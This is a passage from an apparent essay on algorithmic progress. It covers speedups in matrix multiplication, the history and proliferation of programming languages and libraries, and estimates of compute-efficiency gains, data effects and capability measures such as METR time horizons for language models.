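| C with loops reordered | 3 minutes | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisations on | 55 seconds | 3.3 | 385 |
| Work split among all cores | 3.0 seconds | 18 | 6,921 |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.3 seconds | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 seconds | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 seconds | 1.8 | 53,292 |

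The program computes each entry of the product by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results. The whole product takes 4,096³ (about 69 billion) multiplications, and every version in the table does all of them.

Python is slow because a program called the interpreter reads each instruction and works out how to carry it out every time that instruction runs. C is instead compiled directly into machine code before the program runs, according to slides from UC Riverside. In a loop that repeats 69 billion times, the interpreter's overhead takes up nearly all the running time.

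Reordering the loops helps because a processor fetches numbers from memory in small blocks of neighbours, typically eight at a time, and C stores a matrix row by row. A program that moves along a row uses all eight numbers in a block, while one that moves down a column uses only one and may have to fetch the same block again for the next column. Splitting the matrices into submatrices also reduces memory traffic, because each submatrix can stay in the processor's fast local memory while the program works on it. Vector instructions carry out the same operation on several numbers at once.

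The compiler itself contributes a factor of about 6 (3.3 × 1.9), which is between Scott's two averages. Without the factor of 18 from the extra cores, which count as hardware, the total speedup is still about 3,000. As in the SAT experiment, each step's share of the speedup depends partly on the order of the steps.

None of this changes the asymptotic complexity, since the work still grows as n³. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm lowers the exponent by replacing every eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. For matrices of this size, it could reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of five. Sherry and Thompson's measure includes gains like Strassen's but none of the 53,292-fold speedup.

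The gain in input size is more modest. Because the work grows as n³, a 53,292-fold speedup lets a user multiply matrices with about 38 times as many rows in the same time. In the 5.8 hours that Python needs for 4,096 rows, the fastest version could handle about 154,000 rows. But each of those matrices would take up 190 gigabytes, so many users would run out of memory first.

The table also doesn't show how speed changed over time. C dates from the early 1970s and Python from 1991, so a programmer who moved from C to Python made this calculation 18 times slower. The fastest version already reaches 42 percent of the machine's peak arithmetic speed, so further tuning could gain at most a factor of 2.4. Programmers can recover this lost speed only once, and the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that future gains of this kind will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

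Matrix multiplication is also not typical of what people write in Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says in its introduction that Python is "completely unsuited" to this problem, so the results exaggerate the difference. A program that spends most of its time waiting for a disk or a website would barely speed up if it were rewritten in C.

### Running time and programmers' time

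Programmers accepted slow languages because they valued other properties more. In his lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), Leiserson compares performance to a currency that can "buy" properties such as clarity, reliability and ease of use. For decades, faster chips made up for the lost speed, as he explains in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then coders have to get smarter* (2020). Some improvements in languages would therefore appear as declines in a speed test.

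*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a simulation of a biochemical process that its author wrote in Python in a few days, then spent three more days rewriting and tuning in C. The C version was about a hundred times as fast and gave usable results on a laptop in an hour, so the Python version would have needed about four days. After subtracting the three days of rewriting, the C version would have saved only about a day for a single set of results, but more than five weeks for ten sets.

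The matrix example complicates this picture, because the basic C program isn't much harder to write than the Python one, since both consist of three short nested loops. Switching to C therefore gives an 18-fold gain for little extra effort. Unless somebody else has already done the work, the further factor of about 3,000 takes much more effort, because the later steps require knowledge of memory, cores and vector instructions.

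### Early languages and one small algorithm

The first programmers had no high-level languages, so they wrote in machine code, the numeric instructions of one particular computer. In *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976) surveyed about 20 attempts at a high-level language from 1945 to 1957, and compared them by writing the same small algorithm in each, as far as they could.

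The algorithm, which they called TPK, has no practical use. It reads eleven numbers and goes through them in reverse order. For each number t, it calculates √|t| + 5t³ and prints the result, or "TOO LARGE" if the result is over 400. For an input of 4 it prints 322 (2 + 320), and for an input of 5 it prints "TOO LARGE" because the result is about 627.

Most of the early languages couldn't express even this program exactly. Some had only whole numbers, so Knuth and Trabb Pardo rounded the square roots down. With an input of 3, the program then gives 136 instead of 136.7. Some languages couldn't print words, so the program had to print 999 instead of the warning. Others had no way to define a function, or no instructions for input and output.

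These limits did not make the calculation impossible, since a programmer could always write it in machine code. Nearly all later languages can express any algorithm in principle, so a new language widens coverage in a weaker sense, by making a method practical for people who would otherwise have given up or never tried.

The oldest language in the survey, Konrad Zuse's Plankalkül, was among the most advanced. Zuse designed it in 1945, after bombing had destroyed most of his computers. He used it to write algorithms for sorting, arithmetic, testing whether a network is connected, and playing chess, which took up 49 pages. His way of building complex data out of simpler parts didn't reappear in programming languages until the late 1950s. But he had no machine that could run such programs, and the full manuscript wasn't published until 1972.

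### Languages for classes of problems

In the late 1950s several languages succeeded by each serving one group of users well. Fortran, IBM's language for numerical work, let scientists write formulas almost as they would on paper. Wegner (1976), in *Programming Languages*, recalls that many people doubted that a compiler could produce efficient enough code, and that Fortran proved them wrong. The compiler's efficiency affected whether people would use the language at all, because few users of an expensive computer would have accepted code that ran ten times slower than hand-written machine code.

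The committee for COBOL, a programming language for business, formed in May 1959 and finished the specifications by December, according to *Programming Languages* (Sammet, 1972). Jean Sammet, who had helped develop the language, describes attempts to make programs resemble English and independent of any one type of computer. A payroll program could contain the line "MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY", where Fortran would have used a formula.

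Wegner thought COBOL's English wording helped executives read programs but didn't help anyone write them or find mistakes. He considered its treatment of data more important. A program had a separate part that described its files and records, such as a record of an employee's name, hours and hourly rate. Payroll involves little arithmetic and many records, so this suited businesses better than anything in Fortran. The US Department of Defense also required COBOL on its computers, and it became the most widely used language of the 1970s.

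Lisp was designed for problems whose data have no fixed shape. In Lisp, the formula 2 × (x + 3) is a list that contains another list, and longer formulas can have lists nested to any depth. A program that simplifies formulas can call itself on each inner list, then combine the results. Early Fortran didn't allow a routine to call itself, because its designers wanted the compiler to calculate in advance how much memory a program would need. Fortran programmers could get around this by writing code to keep a list of unfinished steps, which Lisp kept automatically. Lisp became the main language of artificial intelligence research.

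SQL, which IBM developed in the 1970s for databases, lets users describe the data they want and leaves the choice of method to the software. Sammet had predicted in 1972 that programs would specify more of what to do and less of how to do it, and that compilers would choose between alternative algorithms.

Suppose a shop wants a list of 100,000 orders with the address of each customer, and it has 10,000 customers. Comparing every order with every customer takes a billion comparisons. If the database has an index, a structure that keeps the customers in order, it can find each one in at most 14 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. That makes 1.4 million comparisons in total, about 700 times fewer. The shop's request stays the same, so a program written before the index existed runs faster without any changes. If the billion comparisons were written into the loops of a Fortran program,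 a programmer would have to replace the algorithm to get the same speedup.

### How many languages there are

Sammet counted over 170 programming languages in use in the United States in 1972, about half of them for specialised fields such as civil engineering, simulation and the control of machine tools. Her list of reasons for creating languages suggests that this count is not a useful measure of problem coverage, because only a few languages came from a new idea or a new field of application. Others existed because somebody disliked the available ones, didn't know that a suitable one existed, or thought designing a language would be fun.

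She considered 13 of the more than 200 languages developed since 1952 to be of major significance. Many of the rest were short-lived. Only ten languages appear on all three of the lists she compared, from about 1960, 1967 and 1971.

Counts from different sources are hardly comparable. In 1966 Peter Landin quoted a figure of 1,700 special languages in over 700 application areas, ten times Sammet's later count. *The next 7000 programming languages* (Chatley, Donaldson and Mycroft) repeats that figure and cites a 2010 survey that found 56 languages in active use. *How Many Programming Languages are there in the World?* (Yunits, 2017) compares several catalogues, the largest being HOPL's *Online Historical Encyclopaedia of Programming Languages*.

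| Source | Number of languages | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 survey | 56 | Languages found in GitHub projects or as tags on Stack Overflow, two websites for programmers |
| Sammet, 1972 | Over 170 | Languages in use in the United States |
| TIOBE index | About 250 | Languages with a Wikipedia page and over 5,000 search results |
| Wikipedia | Over 700 | Notable languages, excluding some types |
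| The Language List | About 2,500 | Popular languages and many that exist only in publications |
| HOPL | 8,945 | Languages from the 18th century to the present |

The more than fiftyfold difference between Sammet's count of 170 languages for 1972 and HOPL's 8,945 doesn't reflect growth alone, because HOPL includes dead languages, which Sammet left out, and covers the whole world. Even with identical rules, two people could disagree on what counts as a separate language. Sammet's example is SIMSCRIPT, a simulation language with five versions that could count as one language or five.

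These catalogues show that people kept creating languages, and the share Sammet counted as specialised shows that many were designed for particular fields. But the number of languages doesn't measure how many new problems became solvable. A language for bridge design may contain only methods that engineers already used by hand, while a single new Fortran routine could solve a problem for the first time.

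### From special languages to libraries

Sammet expected the number of specialised languages to keep growing, partly because each could include algorithms already known in its field. Libraries now provide many of these algorithms. An engineer in the 1960s who wanted to simulate a queue might have learned GPSS, a simulation language, but today's engineer can import a simulation library into Python. Chatley and colleagues observe that programmers now usually adapt a language to their field with libraries, and that languages with many libraries tend to be popular.

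Libraries can also remove the trade-off between speed and labour. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* times the multiplication of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in Python, first with three loops and then with NumPy, a library for numerical work. The loops took over two minutes and NumPy took 0.04 seconds, more than 3,000 times as fast. NumPy passes the multiplication to code that specialists have tuned in the ways described above. According to the MIT course notes *Memory and Matrices*, nearly all software for such calculations depends on a few highly optimised libraries.

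A Python user can run fast library code with one line, but only for the operations the library covers. One method for finding the shortest routes between all points of a network uses the same three loops as matrix multiplication, but it adds instead of multiplying and takes the smallest result instead of the sum. The standard matrix routines don't cover this variation, so a Python user without a suitable library may have to use slow Python loops.

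Libraries also spread bad implementations. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a routine in scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, that counted how often an English word and a French word occurred in matching sentences. It checked every possible pair of words against every sentence, which takes 90 trillion checks with 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentences. Going through the sentences instead, and counting only the word pairs that occur in them, takes about 10 million steps when sentences average ten words. This change cut the running time from days or longer to under a second. Every user of the original routine had been running the same slow code, so one correction to the library could speed it up for all of them.

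The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which Python programmers download libraries, grew from 311,063 packages in 2021 to 736,344 in March 2026, an average of 19 percent a year, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026). PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, and by January 2026 the index had over a million users, according to Maria's *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (2026).

The growth rate is close to the 21 percent a year of the 1960s magazine list of applications, and similar caution applies. Of the packages that piwheels counted, 29 percent have only ever had one version, which suggests many were soon abandoned. One package exists only to tell users that their version of Python is too old or too new for another program. More than 20,000 are add-ons for Odoo, a suite of business software, and thousands of others only connect a Python program to an online service. AI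 may also be inflating the numbers, since *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) attributes a 30 percent rise in weekly releases since 2025 to packages written with AI.

Counting packages is also a poor way to measure coverage because packages differ so much in scope. A single package containing a SAT solver can be used to schedule exams, check circuits and answer questions in mathematics. A thousand Odoo add-ons, by contrast, may contain no new method. But most users need to find a package for their problem, and an index with twice as many packages is more likely to have one.

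### How much of algorithmic progress comes from languages

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* claims that a "huge chunk" of the efficiency gains attributed to algorithms really came from C compilers, SQL databases and, more recently, faster JavaScript. Its evidence is personal experience, which it presents as a reason to consider the idea rather than as proof.

Measurements of compilers for established languages don't support it. Scott's averages imply gains of 2.7 to 4.8 percent a year, compared with 15 percent for the median family of textbook algorithms at an input size of one million. Compilers did almost as well as algorithms on small inputs, since the median family improved by only 6 percent a year at an input size of one thousand. Kapoulkine's test suggests that compiler gains have since slowed to little more than 1 percent a year.

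Compilers also can't explain much of the progress in solvers. Sherry and Thompson count steps, so their figures exclude the effect of compilers, but solver comparisons measure running times and may include some of it. Even if the old integer-programming solvers that Koch and colleagues tested were built with compilers from about 2001, Proebsting's law would account for a factor of about 2.2 over twenty years, out of a total speedup of 50.

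Databases and new implementations of slow languages are better candidates. According to the essay, adding an index is probably the most common algorithmic improvement in ordinary software, and it often makes a query thousands of times faster. But the idea of an index is far older than most of the programs that benefit from it. The essay's biggest examples outside databases also come from people who replaced a wasteful method in existing software, such as the word-counting routine and a Facebook algorithm that estimates how close a person is to each friend. Reducing the Facebook algorithm's work from n⁴ to n² made it about 250,000 times as fast for someone with 500 friends. These speedups were real and recent for the people running the programs, but few would appear in a history of new algorithms.

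Wegner's history of programming languages also suggests that later gains came mostly from applying existing ideas. In 1976 he wrote that programmers had discovered and put into practice "a remarkably large number" of the basic concepts by 1960. In his account, researchers elaborated and analysed those concepts in the 1960s, then turned to managing large programs in the 1970s. Four decades later, Chatley and colleagues similarly wrote that much of what modern languages offer already existed by 1966.

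If that is right, new language concepts can't explain much of the progress since the 1960s, but the spread of older ones could explain a good deal of it, because most programmers got access to them much later. Java brought automatic memory management, which Lisp had by 1960, to a mass audience in the 1990s. Lisp and related languages also let programmers pass a function to an operation that applies it to every item in a list, an idea that mainstream languages have adopted only recently. Chatley and colleagues attribute this adoption partly to multicore processors, which can split such an operation among their cores when no item's result depends on another's.

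## Machine learning: cheaper training and more tasks

In the examples so far, a person worked out the method that solves each problem. In machine learning, people instead write a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters, until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. Researchers can reduce the computation a training procedure needs, as they can with any other algorithm. But the trained network, or model, may also do tasks that nobody had in mind when they wrote the procedure, and measurements of training computation don't include this.

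### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Researchers measure compute efficiency gains by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach the same score on a test. They count computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. If a model from 2020 needed 10²¹ operations and one from 2023 needed 10²⁰, the gain is tenfold, or a factor of 2.15 a year.

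The 25-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition had grown to 44-fold by 2019, so the computation needed to match AlexNet halved roughly every 15 months over seven years.

The usual score for language models is the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/200 would have a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. Its perplexity would be 200, because it is as uncertain as someone choosing at random among 200 tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

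Few published models have exactly the same loss, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula relating loss to model size, amount of training text and date. It found that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that this compounds to 22,000-fold over roughly ten years, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

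Later estimates vary widely. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, lists several in his essay for Epoch AI, including two from his own papers, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Scher's range is an 80 percent interval and the others are 95 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
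| Ho and others, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide mainly because companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a long trend. Some individual comparisons give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Ho treats such cases as outliers.

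The statistical fits have a different weakness. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any one time, but some are well ahead. If the labs with the best methods also use the most computation, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho accepts the criticism. His guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

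Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this figure counts some hardware growth twice. If a company using 60 percent of its chips' capacity doubles the number of chips, the extra communication between them might lower utilization to 40 percent. Engineers who then bring it back to 60 percent would count this as a 1.5-fold improvement. Multiplying that by the doubling in chips would give a threefold increase, but the company's useful computation would only have doubled.

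### The price of running a model

A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, and found that it fell rapidly for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute an efficiency gain of about threefold a year to algorithms.

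This is close to several of the estimates for training, but the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it can move in opposite directions. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with half as many parameters needs about half as much computation to run. A company can make up for the smaller size by training on much more text. Patel and Han, in an experiment published through the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, note that leading models may train on up to 100 times as much text as would be best if only training computation mattered. Companies accept this less efficient training because the resulting models take less computation to run.

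Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation needed to train the larger model first. Distillation makes existing capabilities affordable to more people, and the small models improve as the large ones do.

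### When the old method can't reach the new score

The measured gain also depends on which score researchers choose. Suppose two training methods compare like this:

| Score | Operations, old method | Operations, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Middle | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| High | Never reaches it | 10²¹ | Undefined |

If the old method's best result was the low score, the new method matches it with a tenth of the computation. If the new method's best result is the middle score, the old method would need a hundred times as much computation to match it. At the high score there is no ratio. Forecasters usually care about the best current models, so they need the comparison at higher scores, but historical data mostly provide it at lower ones because almost nobody trains an obsolete method at modern scale.

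Scoring models by loss, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* does, has another limitation. The researchers told MIT CSAIL that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks like coding and mathematics, which developers can tune a model to perform.

Byrnes lists several changes that he considers important but hard to express as efficiency:

- training on human feedback, where people compare a model's answers and further training favours the ones they prefer
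- "reasoning", where a model writes out long intermediate steps before answering, usually after training on problems with checkable answers
- models that handle images or sound as well as text
- tools and interfaces.

He treats methods for handling long documents separately, as very important but something he couldn't quantify.

One reader replied that the first two belong with ordinary efficiency gains, because a small model with the extra training can match a larger one without it, and the ratio of their training compute measures the gain. Ho and a co-author estimated this gain for early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

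The reply is right for tests on which a larger model could have reached the same score without the extra training. It is wrong for images, since a text-only model can't describe a photograph however long it trains. Reasoning is an intermediate case. The same reader thought it had enabled models to do advanced mathematics and much programming for the first time. If so, the tenfold figure describes the gain on problems that older models could already partly solve, and there is no comparable figure for the rest.

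### Where the measured gain came from

A 22,000-fold gain is surprising because language models have changed less than one would expect from such a gain. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have broadly similar designs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain the gain through experiments. The team trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

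| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text | 1.87 |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
| Position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms each intermediate result | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 |

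Even these figures overstate the total. When the team put four older components back at once, efficiency fell by only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.43-fold loss expected from the individual results. The older components had worked well together, so swapping them one at a time exaggerates what each modern version contributes. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

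The team then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard network for language before Transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. At the same loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. From other research, the team included factors of 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which each token uses only part of the network), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product of all four factors is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

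### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor comes from the size of the training run. The team trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that loss fell more steeply for Transformers as computation increased. In the first version of the paper, as quoted by Epoch AI, the efficiency gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

The team's formula for the modern Transformer, where C is the number of operations, is approximately

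loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 stands for unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the rest of the Transformer's loss by about 19 percent. The reduction is smaller for an LSTM, so it needs an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's computation to reach the same loss. The gain rises from 6.3 to 26 over a thirtyfold increase in computation, which is a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase. If this continued up to 10²³ operations, the gain would reach about 14,000.

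The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a better division of the computing budget between model size and training text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the same budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 a study led by Jared Kaplan favoured large models. GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind found with a model called Chinchilla that about 20 tokens per parameter works better. For the same number of operations as GPT-3, that ratio would mean about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

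The revised paper applies these results to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for 2023. The factors multiply, so the fairest way to compare them is to count the doublings each provides.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of the budget | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
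| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team suggests that better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

The extrapolation is a serious weakness. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 depends on the trend holding as computation grows by a further factor of more than 100,000. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, twice the revised figure. If the difference in slope between the two networks is 25 percent larger or smaller than estimated, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. The team also had little earlier research on how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

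The basic finding doesn't depend on the exact total, and it affects how to read any yearly rate. Suppose a company adopts mixture of experts and then trains ever larger models without changing anything else. Its efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The company invents nothing during this period, so the 63 percent comes from using an old invention at a larger scale.

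This is the strongest case so far for Hanson's idea that better hardware makes existing algorithms more valuable. It also means small developers gained much less. The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware did. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates innovations that depend on large amounts of computation from those that don't, to assess whether restricting access to hardware would slow AI progress.

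The history now contains two large discoveries and many small ones, which gives forecasters a poor basis for a smooth trend. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence against extrapolating from the past. That seems fair, since nobody knows whether another change as large as the Transformer will come, and such a change might look unimpressive in small experiments at first.

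### Better training data

The LSTM comparison used the same text for every model, so it couldn't test the effect of better data. Patel and Han tested this in an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one published collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it most.

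Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out pages likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent. If they were fully independent, using the newest text and the newest recipe together would give a 44-fold gain. But Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with the components of the Transformer, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total.

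They also doubt that the result carries over to the largest models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can also learn from poorer text and may run out of data if the selection is too strict. And they think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. These problems never occur in small experiments, so an efficiency gain measured on small models doesn't include the benefit of preventing them.

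Measured efficiency depends heavily on the test. The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse as training data than the 2019 web pages. Patel and Han suggest that these subjects were little help with general English questions. A model trained on the Pile may well have handled code and patents better, but on these benchmarks the wider range of subjects showed up as a loss of efficiency.

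Byrnes roughly estimates how much of the fall in training costs comes from better data. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. A recent program called nanochat can train a model to the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The total reduction comes from actual costs, but the split is his guess: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the code to the hardware, and 8 from better data.

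Epoch AI also mentions that models improved over the year before Ho's essay even though training computation grew little. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain this improvement, which is another reason to think data matters. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models can attempt tasks.

Whether filtering training text counts as algorithmic progress depends partly on the definition, since a program does the selecting. For a forecast, the limit on how far developers can filter the existing web matters more. New sources of data don't have that limit and can also let a model learn new subjects.

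### One model for many tasks

People used to write separate programs for translation, spelling correction and answering questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the techniques of modern AI mostly make use of one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He grants that from a distance they can look like a similar collection of techniques for particular capabilities.

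Prediction can cover many tasks because ordinary text contains examples of them. A model has to add to predict what follows "17 + 25 =", and it has to translate to predict the English half of a bilingual leaflet from the German half. Training rewards improvement on both tasks without anyone writing an algorithm for either, and a user can then choose a task by describing it.

Like a SAT solver, one model can handle many problems. But the user can describe the problem in an ordinary sentence instead of translating it into an exact form, so the model can also do tasks that nobody knows how to state precisely, such as making a letter more polite. Unlike a SAT solver, the model doesn't guarantee that its answer is correct.

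Wider coverage of this kind can be extremely inefficient. Suppose someone asks a model with 100 billion parameters to sort 1,000 names, and the sorted list is 3,000 tokens long. Writing it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons. The model uses tens of billions of times as many steps and may still leave out a name. It should instead write a short program that calls a library routine, though there is no such efficient alternative for writing the polite letter.

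Developers can widen coverage further without improving the underlying predictor. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from later training. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after the first stage of training but overall capability scores of 127 and 149.

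Loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so it can't reflect this improvement. An efficiency estimate based on loss would show no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

Covering new tasks still takes work, but that work has shifted from writing algorithms to collecting data. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given number of examples. He thinks developers have instead greatly improved the data and widened its range. On that view, much of the recent growth in coverage came from adding examples of more kinds of work.

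If every job needs its own millions of recorded examples, coverage will grow slowly, one occupation at a time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. How quickly coverage grows depends on how well training on some tasks carries over to others, which can't be inferred from a speedup on a fixed task.

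### Replaced tests and combined scores

As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, as they do with solver benchmarks. In AI, the new benchmark often also covers a different kind of work. For example, researchers may replace a set of school mathematics problems with one on repairing software. A chart of scores on either benchmark shows improvement at one kind of work, but neither chart shows the move from one kind to the other.

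*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on two benchmarks link them.

In a simplified example, model 1 scores 50 percent on test A and model 2 scores 90 percent. On test B, model 2 scores 20 percent and model 3 scores 60 percent. The method converts each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 0 and 2.2 on test A, and −1.4 and 0.4 on test B. Model 2 is therefore 2.2 points above model 1, and model 3 is 1.8 points above model 2. This places model 3 4.0 points above model 1, although the two never took the same test.

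This solves the problem of tests becoming too easy, but it treats all the tests as measuring a single ability. If test A is algebra and test B is software repair, model 3 could get the same higher number than model 2 by improving only at algebra or only at software repair. We can't tell how much of a 22-point rise, like the one from GPT-4o to o3, came from doing the same tasks more reliably and how much came from doing new ones.

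Measuring loss on the same text for years avoids both replacement and stitching. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

However, the newer models may have used far more computation, so a faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean a faster gain in efficiency. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and much more computation at once. SemiAnalysis's account of the shared base model fits this explanation. Without figures for the computation behind each model, outsiders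 can't tell how much of the acceleration came from better methods.

### How long and how varied the tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures coverage more directly by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate changes with the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

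In March 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at around 50 minutes. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such progress is also getting harder to measure.

METR explains that a time horizon refers to human working time, and that a model that succeeds usually finishes much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most real work. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

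A success rate of 50 percent is also too low for many uses. Suppose a model with a five-hour horizon is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. It would then succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about four minutes. Real failures may not follow this pattern, but which tasks a model covers depends on how reliable the user needs it to be.

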